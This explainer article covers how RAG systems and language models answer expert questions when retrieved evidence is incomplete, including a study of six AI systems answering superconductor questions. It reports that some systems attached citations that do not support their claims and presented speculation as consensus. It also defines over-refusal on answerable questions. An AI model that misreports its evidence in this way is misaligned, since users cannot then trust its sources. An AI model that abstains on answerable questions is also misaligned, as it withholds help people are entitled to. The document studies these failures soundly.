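# Why language models answer the same expert question differently when the retrieved evidence is incomplete

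## How a model answers from retrieved documents, and where two models can part ways

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by searching a collection of documents and giving the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under this name. A language model stores much factual knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That knowledge stops at the date of training, leaves out private documents, and is hard to inspect or correct. Retrieved text can supply some of what is missing, and a reader can check it.

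Often the passages contain only part of the information needed to answer the question. Models that receive the same technical question and the same incomplete passages can then give conflicting answers. One model lists five facts and another lists twelve. A third replies that the documents are not enough to give an answer, while a fourth states that the subject of the question does not exist.

### From the question to the answer

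Before any question arrives, the system cuts its documents into chunks of no more than a few hundred tokens each, according to a primer by the AI company Anthropic (a token is a word or a piece of one). A second, smaller model, called an embedding model, converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question comes in, the system converts it into a vector too and picks the chunks whose vectors are closest.

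Only a few passages remain after this step. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and retrieved five or ten per question during training. The set-up in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also keeps five. By default, a file-search tool from OpenAI allows up to 20 chunks of 800 tokens, or 16,000 tokens in total. It also rewrites the question, splits a complex one into several searches and re-sorts the results. Two products that search the same collection can therefore give their models quite different evidence.

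The system then pastes the question and the retrieved passages, called the context, into a prompt. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking* uses a plain template, "Based on the following context, answer the question," which does not specify what the model should do if the context falls short. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) adds instructions to use only the context and to reply NOT_FOUND if the answer is not there. In the original 2020 system, the generator worked from individual passages, and a formula combined the resulting probabilities. When all the passages are in one prompt, the model itself has to reconcile them.

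An answer can get lost at any of these stages, and Muthyam tracks the losses separately. Splitting a document into chunks can separate a fact from the sentence that explains it. In Muthyam's pipeline, a filter also discards very short chunks, so a fact at the end of an article may be lost before the search begins. The search can miss the right chunk, or find it when the prompt has no room for it. Even when the fact is in the prompt, the model may not use it.

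A search by similarity of meaning returns the closest passages it finds, however distant, even if the collection has nothing on the point. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold a page. The model still gets its usual five or twenty passages, so their number does not show that evidence is missing.

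### Sufficient and insufficient context

A passage can be closely related to a question and still not answer it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a context as sufficient for a question if and only if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. "Plausible" here means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace.

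The definition of sufficient context concerns only the question and the text, so one can apply it without knowing the correct answer. A context that settles the question with a wrong answer therefore still counts as sufficient.

Under this definition, context can be sufficient when the answer requires combining facts, but not when it requires assuming a link the context doesn't state. If a passage states that Bob's mother was born in New York, Joren and colleagues do not count that as enough to conclude that Bob was born there. The context would be sufficient if it also stated that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

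Incompleteness takes several forms, and they tempt a model in different ways.

- The fact is absent. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what a 404 error is, and why one appears, is on topic from start to finish and never mentions a laboratory.
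- The context has the fact, but too coarsely. Joren and colleagues take the question of which country Ali lives in, with a passage that places Ali in Paris. That could be Paris in France or Paris in Texas. A further sentence about a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.
- The context covers one part of the question. Someone wants to know when and where a film director was born, and the passages give only the year.
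- The answer is spread over several documents and the search found only some of them. Chen and colleagues use the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage gives the director's name, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives Bong's year of birth. Either passage alone is insufficient.

Joren and colleagues also count inconclusive and contradictory contexts as insufficient. In all these cases, the prompt looks the same whether the collection never held the missing fact or the search failed to find it. So a model that infers "this does not exist" from "no passage mentions this" needs a further reason to think the passages would have mentioned it if it existed.

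### What a model can do about a gap

The *Parasite* question can illustrate most of the terms. Suppose the search has returned one passage that names Bong as the director and another that mentions an award the film won in 2019, but neither includes his year of birth.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge ("parametric knowledge" in many papers) | What the model learned in training and stores in its weights | The model can produce Bong's year of birth, 1969, from memory |
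| Closed-book answer | An answer from prior knowledge alone, with no retrieved text | "1969", from a prompt that holds only the question |
| Gap-filling | Supplying, from prior knowledge or guesswork, a fact that the context does not contain | "1969", from a prompt with the two passages above |
| Abstention | Replying that the available information does not settle the question | "The passages do not give the director's year of birth" |
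| Over-refusal | Abstaining on a question that the available information does answer | The same reply when a third passage gives the year |
| Premise denial | Asserting, without grounds, that the thing in question does not exist | "*Parasite* had no director" |

Researchers disagree about whether a model should fill gaps in the evidence from memory, even when the fact it supplies is right. For Joren and colleagues, the ideal model answers correctly when the context and its prior knowledge are together sufficient, and abstains otherwise. By that standard, "1969" is a success. Chen and colleagues object to training that rewards correct answers from memory as though the evidence had supported them, because retrieval is meant to supply what memory lacks or gets wrong. A user who wants the truth will grade the same reply differently from one who wants to know what a set of files contains.

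Questions that call for a list need two more measures. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that are listed. If there are ten correct items and a model lists eight items, six of them correct, its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. If it then adds four more items, one of them correct, its recall rises to 70% and its precision drops to 7/12, or about 58%. An over-inclusive answer is a list that mixes wrong or unsupported items with correct ones.

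### When answering pays

Whether to state a doubtful fact or leave it out is a bet. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one cost c, and abstaining earn 0. If the model's confidence, its probability of being right, is p, then:

expected score of answering = p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

which is above 0 exactly when p > c/(1 + c)

A model should state a fact rather than withhold it when its confidence is above the answering threshold, c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use penalties of 1, 3 and 9 in their tests, which give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With no penalty the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making, which is why grading by accuracy alone rewards guessing. The rule is much older than language models. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*,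 traces the option of declining to answer to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

Other scoring scales give the same rule, that the model should answer when p, its probability of being right, is above t. Kalai and colleagues tell the model that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so the expected score from answering is p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets these scores at 1 − t, −t and 0, so the expected score from answering is p − t.

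No single value of c is right for every purpose. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym expansion does less harm than a made-up elevator load limit. Most users never state a penalty, so a model's threshold in everyday use depends on its training and instructions.

### Two models, six candidate facts

In an invented example, someone asks about the side effects of a drug, and the retrieved passages only partly cover the subject. Models A and B arrive at the same six candidates with the same confidences. Model A gives a candidate if its confidence is above 0.3, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.43, while model B uses a threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a penalty of about 2.33.

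| Candidate | Basis | Confidence | A (threshold 0.3) | B (threshold 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | Two passages | 0.95 | lists it | lists it |
| Nausea | One passage | 0.85 | lists it | lists it |
| Dizziness | A passage on "nervous complaints" | 0.60 | lists it | omits it |
| Rash | A passage on a related drug | 0.45 | lists it | omits it |
| Insomnia | Prior knowledge only | 0.35 | lists it | omits it |
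| Hair loss | A guess | 0.15 | omits it | omits it |

Model A lists five side effects and model B lists two, although both assign the same probability to each candidate. If those probabilities are accurate, on average 3.2 of A's five items will be right, a precision of 64%, compared with 1.8 of B's two, or 90%. B has lower recall because it omits three of A's candidates, which would add 1.4 right items on average.

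Neither list is a mistake, because each has the higher expected score under its own model's penalty. Under A's penalty, the expected score is 2.43 for A's list and 1.71 for B's. Under B's penalty, it is 1.33 for B's list and −1.00 for A's. These scores treat each item separately. A grade for the whole list, such as F1, which combines precision and recall, calls for a different threshold. A model with a threshold of 0.97 would list nothing and reply that the documents do not settle the question. Denying the premise is different from declining to answer, because "this drug has no side effects" is itself an answer and incurs the penalty c if it is wrong.

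Model C also has a threshold of 0.7, but its confidences are different. It reads the same passages as B but learned more about this family of drugs in training, and it gives less weight to the single passage on nausea. Model D has a threshold of 0.3 and lower confidence throughout.

| Candidate | C's confidence | C (threshold 0.7) | D's confidence | D (threshold 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 0.95 | lists it | 0.60 | lists it |
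| Nausea | 0.65 | omits it | 0.40 | lists it |
| Dizziness | 0.40 | omits it | 0.25 | omits it |
| Rash | 0.90 | lists it | 0.20 | omits it |
| Insomnia | 0.75 | lists it | 0.10 | omits it |
| Hair loss | 0.10 | omits it | 0.05 | omits it |

Model C lists headache, rash and insomnia, while Model B lists headache and nausea. Both use the same threshold, so their lists differ only because they assign different probabilities to the symptoms.

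When two models have the same confidence in each item, every item listed by the model with the higher threshold also appears in the other model's list, as all of B's items appear in A's. B and C each name something that the other omits, which a difference in threshold alone could not produce. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applies the same logic to a single model under several stated thresholds. If the model's confidence in each item stays fixed, it cannot decline an item at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one.

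A model's answer alone doesn't reveal its confidence or its threshold. Model D, with a low threshold and low confidence, produces exactly B's list, so someone who sees only the two answers would think the models were the same. Telling them apart requires measuring confidence separately from the decision to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, do this by putting each question to a model twice. The first time, the model has to choose an answer, which yields a measure of its confidence, and the second time it may abstain. They describe the model's overall behavior as two stages, forming a confidence and comparing it with a threshold, but they don't claim to have located these stages in its circuitry. Signal-detection theory, long used in psychology, makes a similar distinction between how well an observer's evidence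 tells signal from noise (sensitivity) and how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal (the criterion). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this theory to language models.

Frequent abstention is weak evidence that a model is applying a threshold. Moon notes that merely listing "I abstain" as a permitted reply in the instructions can increase abstentions, whatever the stated penalty. To apply a threshold, a model also needs a usable estimate of p, which a scoring rule cannot provide.

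Instructions can change what p refers to. If a prompt only asks for the side effects, p for insomnia is the probability that the drug causes insomnia, which model C puts at 0.75. Muthyam's instruction to use only the context makes inclusion depend on whether the passages support the item, and they don't support insomnia. A model that follows this instruction leaves insomnia out even though its beliefs and threshold haven't changed, while a model that follows it loosely still includes insomnia.

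Models can also differ in when they end a list. The threshold applies only to candidates that a model evaluates, and a model may stop after three items because a list of three resembles a complete answer, or continue until it has nothing left to add. With A's confidences and threshold, a model that stops at three would list headache, nausea and dizziness, and leave out two items that also meet the threshold.

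## Six AI systems answer physicists' questions about superconductors

Cuprates are ceramics built around layers of copper and oxygen. Some of them conduct electricity without resistance at up to about −140 °C, far warmer than traditional superconductors allow. After four decades and thousands of papers, physicists still disagree about the cause. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya et al., 2025) tested whether AI systems could guide a newcomer through this literature. A panel of 12 specialists wrote 67 questions, and six systems answered them in December 2024. All six have since been superseded, so their grades don't describe current systems, but their answers show in detail how systems that receive the same question come to give different evidence.

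### Different documents and different instructions

The team started from 15 review articles that the experts recommended, gathered the papers those articles cite, and added 28 recent experimental papers, for 3,279 in all. A language model sorted them by title and abstract, which left 1,726 experimental papers. Two of the six systems worked from this collection: NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents a user supplies, and a custom RAG system that the team built around Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other four, ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5, searched the web.

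The web gave those four systems more evidence and a different mix of it. Venugopalan and Kim, two of the study's authors, report in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (2026) that 765 of the experimental papers and 1,553 theoretical ones are openly accessible. The team had to get the other 961 experimental papers from publishers. A web search of this literature could therefore freely reach about two theoretical papers for every experimental one, while the two curated systems had all the experimental papers and almost no theory.

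The systems also received different instructions. The team told NotebookLM to write for a reader with a PhD in physics, prefer experimental sources to theoretical ones, and summarize the major points of view. It also supplied a table of materials and definitions of technical terms. The custom system's prompt also asked for different points of view. Guo and colleagues describe no comparable instructions for the web-based systems, so a higher grade for balance may partly reflect the prompt.

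Nine experts each graded answers to some of the questions, without knowing which system had written them. They graded balance, completeness, brevity and support by evidence as 0 (bad), 1 (ok) or 2 (good). The team kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all six systems on that question and aspect.

NotebookLM ranked first for balance, completeness and evidence. The two accounts conflict on brevity. Guo and colleagues give NotebookLM a slight lead, while Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of the six.

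NotebookLM did much better than the custom system even though both had the same curated papers, so the papers alone don't explain its lead. Its answers were more complete, with a p-value of about 0.0007 (the probability of a gap at least that large if the two systems were equally good). The custom system's completeness did not differ significantly from that of any web-based system, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.62. On evidence, it probably ranked below three of the web-based systems, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini. When each was compared with NotebookLM using the same number of grades, the p-value was about 0.0000002 for the custom system and 0.01 to 0.04 for the other three, which suggests that the custom system was further behind. Guo and colleagues attribute the custom system's poor results to its simple text search.

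### Ten lines of evidence and two answers

One question was "What is the evidence supporting the quantum critical point scenario of cuprates?" Doping a cuprate changes its number of mobile charges. A quantum critical point is a doping level at which one phase of the material would change continuously into another at absolute zero. In this scenario, such a point lies hidden beneath the superconducting phase, and fluctuations around it cause the electrons' strange behavior at higher temperatures and perhaps the superconductivity itself.

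The experts expected ten lines of evidence. Some involve the Hall number, an estimate of how many charge carriers a material has, based on the sideways voltage in a magnetic field. Others involve the Fermi surface, the boundary between occupied and empty electron states. The table compares the experts' list with the full answers from the two curated systems.

| Expected evidence | NotebookLM | Custom system |
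|---|---|---|
| Quantum oscillations show the electrons' effective mass diverging | no | no |
| The specific heat at low temperature has a peak | yes | yes |
| The Hall number, extrapolated to absolute zero, has a peak | no | no |
| The Hall number shows the carrier density changing from x to 1 + x, where x is the doping | in part: a change in the Hall coefficient | in part: a similar change, in electron-doped cuprates |
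| The response to a probe depends on the ratio of its frequency to the temperature | no | no |
| Fragments of a Fermi surface ("arcs") give way to a full one | no, only a vague mention of photoemission | no |
| X-ray diffraction measures the distances over which various kinds of order persist | no | no |
| Ultrasound measurements show kinks | no | no |
| Electrical resistivity is linear in temperature down to low temperatures | yes | yes |
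| The thermopower, the voltage from a temperature difference, is large at low temperature | no | no |

Each system gave two of the ten items on the experts' list in full and one in part, a recall of 20% to 30%. The three items were the same, but the answers looked quite different. NotebookLM set out three competing perspectives and added "Planckian dissipation", the observation that electrons near the critical point scatter at about the rate of a proposed universal limit. The custom system included a paragraph on electron-doped cuprates, where neutron scattering finds antiferromagnetism (a regular pattern of opposed magnetic moments) on only one side of the critical doping. Neither addition is on the experts' list, but both may still be correct.

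The prompt may have shortened the answers, because it asked the systems to "answer concisely". Several experts reported better answers after follow-up questions, which suggests that a system could sometimes find more than it gave in its first reply.

Physicists also dispute whether some of the ten items support the scenario at all. Michon, Girod and Taillefer (2018), in *Thermodynamic signatures of quantum criticality in cuprates*, took their specific-heat measurements as evidence for a critical point. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiated roles of Lifshitz transition on thermodynamics and superconductivity in La2-xSrxCuO4*, calculated the specific heat of a related cuprate, lanthanum strontium copper oxide (LSCO), from the measured energies of its electrons. Their calculation reproduced the peak without any contribution from critical fluctuations. They accept that two close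 relatives of LSCO may show an additional effect below 2 kelvin (2°C above absolute zero). They also point out that transport experiments on LSCO show no change from x to 1 + x carriers. Naqib and Islam's review, *Pseudogap in hole doped cuprates* (November 2026), still treats the quantum critical point as one of several competing explanations.

A careful system could therefore leave out an item because it is disputed, or include it with the objection. NotebookLM described the Hall evidence as under debate, but both systems presented the specific-heat peak as support without mentioning the explanation that doesn't require a critical point.

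### How a search misses relevant papers

The systems failed to use some key papers in the collection. Guo and colleagues found that these papers did not explicitly mention quantum critical points. An ultrasound paper, for example, may describe a kink in its measurements without naming the relevant theory. A physicist knows the connection, but a search that compares the wording of the question with that of each passage finds little overlap.

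The sources of the custom system's answer fit this explanation. Two of the four documents it cites are the preprint and the journal version of a paper by Michon and colleagues, which has "quantum criticality" in its title and states the conclusion in the same terms as the question. All five figures that the system returned come from that paper. The wording is also similar. Michon and colleagues write of "classic signatures" seen in heavy-fermion and iron-based superconductors, and the system wrote of a "classic thermodynamic signature" and made the same comparison.

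Evidence that appears only in a figure is even harder to find. One question was about the size of vortices, the whirlpools of current that a magnetic field creates in a superconductor. The experts wanted an image whose scale bar shows a halo about 100 ångströms (10 nanometers) across. Neither of the two systems that could return images found it. The custom system chose figures mainly by their captions and could not read quantities off the images.

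Guo and colleagues compared whole products, which differ in model, prompt and search. In *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, Iorsh, Kapitonov and colleagues (2026) varied only the search. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, on 100 questions about superconductors, using the same prompt with each of four search methods.

Keyword search put a correct paper among its top five results for 66.7% of the questions about the transition temperature of a named material (the temperature below which it superconducts), because a chemical formula is a distinctive string of characters. On the five open questions about evidence, keyword search succeeded on none and search by meaning on two (40%). This is consistent with the experts' complaint, but five questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. For questions that asked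 for all materials above some threshold, keyword search succeeded 7.1% of the time, and a combination of the two methods succeeded 28.6% of the time.

The search method also affected how often the same model declined to answer, which ranged from 84 to 92 of the 100 questions. The model had instructions to abstain when it lacked sufficient evidence, and the evidence was usually insufficient. No method got the passage with the answer into its top ten results for more than 23% of the questions.

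The model also gave wrong answers when the search found the right paper. The transition temperature of niobium diboride is 9.5 K, and search by meaning ranked the correct paper second, but the model did not receive the passage with that value. It received a passage containing the figure 39.0 K and gave that as the answer. The passage was probably about magnesium diboride, a related compound with a transition temperature of 39 K. With the search method that led to the fewest abstentions, the model answered 16 questions. The retrieved text supported all 16 answers, but only four were correct. A stronger model might have noticed that a figure belonged to another compound, but it could not have found 9.5 K in text that did not include it.

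### Outdated claims, weak sources and speculation

A system can also retrieve a relevant paper but misjudge its standing, as the experts saw in NotebookLM's answer about pairing symmetry. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and pairing symmetry describes how the pairing varies with direction. In the simplest case, called s-wave, the pairing is the same in every direction, while in d-wave it vanishes along some directions and has opposite signs on either side of them.

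NotebookLM correctly concluded that the evidence for cuprates favors d-wave pairing. Under a separate heading, it presented s-wave pairing in electron-doped cuprates as a minority view, then added that other evidence points to d-wave pairing in some of these materials. Later papers in the collection had revised the s-wave claim, so NotebookLM was presenting an old result and its correction as a current disagreement.

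A search that ranks papers by similarity of meaning won't necessarily place a correction above the paper it corrects, because both are about the same thing. The instruction to summarize major points of view may have made this worse by encouraging the systems to include a second view even if no one still holds it. The experts thought NotebookLM occasionally presented too many competing viewpoints, but that doing so could also alert students to open questions.

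The same answer wrongly credited neutron scattering with a finding about the pairing in LSCO. Neutron scattering does not probe pairing symmetry, and none of the cited references mentions it. The system seems to have filled a gap with this claim and attached a citation. Two other references had nothing to do with cuprates.

The web-based systems often relied on informal articles and unreviewed preprints. Sometimes they cited theoretical papers and repeated speculative interpretations of an experiment without a caveat. Perplexity illustrated some answers with schematic sketches and artistic renderings from online presentations.

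A related complaint was that the systems reported speculation as scientific consensus. Guo and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on unvetted internet text. But they did not also ask the questions without retrieval, so they cannot tell whether the speculation came from the models' prior knowledge, the retrieved pages, or both. The systems' authoritative tone makes such mistakes hard for a non-expert to spot.

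### A question with one number for an answer

All six systems gave satisfactory answers to the question "At what level of doping does the Lifshitz transition occur in LSCO?" At this transition, the Fermi surface changes shape, from one centered on holes (missing electrons) to one centered on electrons. Every system gave a number, and the two with the curated papers added more context.

Even this number varies in the literature. *Charge density waves in cuprate superconductors beyond the critical doping* (2020) puts the transition near a doping of 0.19, Zhong and colleagues put it at 0.206 to 0.214, and *Electronic structure of quantum materials studied by angle-resolved photoemission spectroscopy* (2020) puts it at about 0.22. Part of the spread is physical, since the three-dimensional structure of LSCO stretches the transition over a range of doping. Two AI systems could therefore give different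 numbers that are both well supported.

Answers will probably differ most on questions like the one about the critical point. To answer it, a system has to find many separate experiments, several of them described in different terms, and no passage shows whether the list is complete. The system also has to decide which contested results to count. Two systems can differ at each of these steps. By contrast, one good passage is enough to answer the question about the Lifshitz transition, because a passage that contains this distinctive phrase is likely to give the doping level too.

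This is an inference from the experts' observations and a few examples, because Guo and colleagues do not report separate grades for each type of question. *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, 2026) offers some support from a setting where the documents and questions were fixed. Two DeepSeek models read the whole source paper behind each of 500 database records and judged whether the recorded value was in the text and whether the text was about the right material. They agreed on both questions for 470 records.

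The two models disagreed over what counted as support. For example, one record gave 29 K for a particular iron-based compound, while the paper gave that figure for the compound's whole family. One model accepted the record and the other rejected it. Both models come from the same developer, which may make them agree more often, and Lu warns that their agreement does not guarantee that a record is right.

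### What newer models do with the same field

Models have improved greatly since 2024 on physics questions with one definite answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the branch of physics that includes superconductivity. The physicists repaired 29 problems and dropped one. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 85.2% and 78.1%. Some of the original problems had left out an assumption needed to reach the intended answer, so some answers marked wrong were reasonable responses to incomplete questions. These scores don't show how well the models survey a disputed literature.

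In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to that task. They took the most-cited tenth of superconductivity papers from each year between 1950 and 2025, about 18,000 papers, and chose nine proposed mechanisms for superconductivity. A language model, usually GPT-5 mini, then rated how strongly each paper's abstract supports each mechanism, from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive). 5,446 papers received at least one score above zero.

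The totals broadly match what specialists would expect. Support for the conventional explanation, pairing through lattice vibrations, dominates the early decades. After the discovery of cuprates, the literature splits among several rival mechanisms, prominently magnetic fluctuations. The mix of explanations also differs between families of materials, so the model was not simply repeating the same one.

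Cheng and colleagues repeated the ratings for 50 randomly chosen papers to see how much they depend on the set-up. They reworded the prompt and the abstracts, varied the randomness of the output, and tried five OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.4. The ranking of the mechanisms and the overall spread of scores changed little. Switching the model caused the largest disagreement.

Here every model received the same abstract, the same nine options and the same scale. None had to search for papers or decide when a list was finished, so the models could differ only in how they read and judged a text. They differed little, but the test was easy. Only about 30% of the papers in the full collection had any score above zero, so perhaps 15 of the 50 test papers supported a mechanism, and the others mainly tested whether the models agreed on zero. Averages can also be stable when models disagree about individual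 papers.

The method also does not prevent speculation from being reported as consensus. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretations, or supporting citations from critical ones. Every model could therefore give a popular but mistaken interpretation a high and stable score.

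## What models do when the documents do not contain the answer

When an answer about superconductors leaves out a fact, either the search missed the fact or the model did not use it. Joren and colleagues separated these two failures for short factual questions. They sorted the questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them, then compared how several models responded in each group. Newer models have replaced the 2024 models they tested, so the percentages they reported are out of date. Later studies found similar behavior in other models, and some looked for the cause in their internal workings.

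### Sorting questions by their evidence

Joren and colleagues had about 1,450 questions to sort, so they used a language model as the rater. It needed only the question and the text, because their definition of sufficient context doesn't depend on the correct answer.

To test the rater, people labeled the context in 115 question-context pairs as sufficient or insufficient. The pairs were deliberately hard, and the insufficient contexts often mentioned the person or thing in the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of the pairs when its prompt included a worked example, and on 87.0% without one. Simply checking whether the context contained the dataset's listed answer gave the same label as people did 80.9% of the time. Gemini's prompt makes it list the smaller questions that lead to the answer, including hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and work through them before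 giving a label.

The questions came from three public datasets. FreshQA contains questions about facts that change over time, along with web pages that people chose as support. MuSiQue combines two to four simple questions into one and supplies 20 text snippets for each combined question. For HotpotQA, whose questions often need two passages, the team ran its own search of Wikipedia and kept the top five results. It cut off every context at 6,000 tokens.

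The rater found the context sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but about 44% of those in each of the other two datasets. Raising the cutoff to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference. Even a well-known test can therefore include questions whose answers aren't in its own documents.

### Right answers, abstentions and wrong answers

Joren and colleagues give the full split of answers, as percentages, for the 115 hand-labeled pairs, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not.

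| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

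With sufficient context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right about equally often, but when they did not answer correctly, Claude mostly abstained while Gemini mostly gave a wrong answer. With insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong about twice as often as the smaller Flash model, which abstained more often. Each question accounts for almost two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

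On the three larger datasets, models were right much more often without sufficient context. The table gives the percentage of right answers, first with sufficient context and then without it.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
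| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Joren and colleagues report that the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, although the lowest figure in their table is 33.3%. The range was lower for the hand-labeled pairs, at 8–23%, probably because the team chose questions that depend on the text.

The prompt may have encouraged some of the wrong answers, because it required the models to use only the search results and finish with "The answer is:", and did not mention abstaining. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of Wikipedia pages and instructed it to reply "Answer not found in the given context" if the pages did not settle the question. It still gave a false answer for 54.3% of the batches that lacked the relevant page. Adding up to eight worked examples to the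 prompt, half of them showing a correct abstention, did not significantly improve the results.

Models given the same instruction and the same documents also differ widely in how often they refuse to answer. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% (Phi-4) and 99.3% (SmolLM2, a very small model) of the questions with insufficient evidence. Larger models did not always refuse more often. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of these questions, while the larger Qwen3-32B answered 48.7%. Qwen3-14B also refused more questions when the evidence was sufficient, 27.0% compared with 11.7% for Qwen3-32B.

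### More right answers and more wrong ones

The evidence seems mixed on whether insufficient context helps or harms. The leading models of 2024 correctly answered a third to three-fifths of the questions with insufficient context. But Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, report that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

The two results are compatible because a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain. If it abstains less, both correct and incorrect answers can become more common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some decline is desirable because the retrieved text often contains the answer.

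Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident. If so, a related passage that doesn't contain the answer can push the model's confidence above its answering threshold without making the answer much more likely to be right. They did not test this explanation directly.

Part of the increase from 10.2% to 66.1% could come from a difference in the questions. The closed-book figure covers all the questions in a dataset, while the other covers only those with insufficient context, which may be harder. The high rates of right answers came mainly from the three larger models. Gemma was right on only 6.9% of the FreshQA questions with insufficient context and 10.1% of those from MuSiQue.

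Retrieval can reduce wrong answers overall. Joren and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, with and without documents, and in both cases the prompt invited it to reply "I don't know." With documents, its abstentions on MuSiQue fell from 29.8% to 11.8%, and its wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2% and abstentions rose slightly. These totals combine questions with sufficient context and questions with insufficient context, so gains on the first group may hide losses on the second.

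### How an answer can be right without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues read through correct answers that models gave with insufficient context and found eight explanations. The simplest is that the model had learned the answer in training. In other cases it may have guessed correctly. A guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, and a question about which of two bands has more members is not much harder. A guess can also be right when the question is ambiguous. One question asks for the spouse of "a cast member" of a film with a large cast, and the model may happen to pick the person the question's author had in mind.

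Sometimes the text supplies part of the answer and the model adds the rest. In one example, the question is who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages state that this is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but not that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, which a model can easily infer. In another, the question is which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses, but the model has to recall the role.

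Some questions need more steps than the rater could follow. One asks how many cyclists have won three major women's races in the same year, which requires cross-checking lists of events and winners year by year. The last explanation is a labeling error, where either the context was wrongly judged insufficient or the answer was wrongly judged right.

Joren and colleagues don't count how often each explanation applies, but they believe that knowledge from training accounts for most of the 35–62%. They also report that after they removed the questions a model could answer with no documents, models were still right in many cases. Partial evidence and luck must therefore explain some of the right answers.

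If one model's answer includes an extra fact that isn't in the documents, the fact may come from greater knowledge from training, a better inference, or a guess. Someone comparing two models can't tell which from the documents alone.

### Attempts at a remedy

One remedy is to train a model on examples in which the right reply is "I don't know". Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B, using 2,000 questions and their documents from either MuSiQue or HotpotQA. One version of the training data kept all the original answers. A second replaced 400 of them, chosen at random, with "I don't know". A third made the same replacement for 400 questions whose documents did not contain enough information to answer them.

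| Training | MuSiQue: right | Abstained | Wrong | HotpotQA: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| Original answers | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
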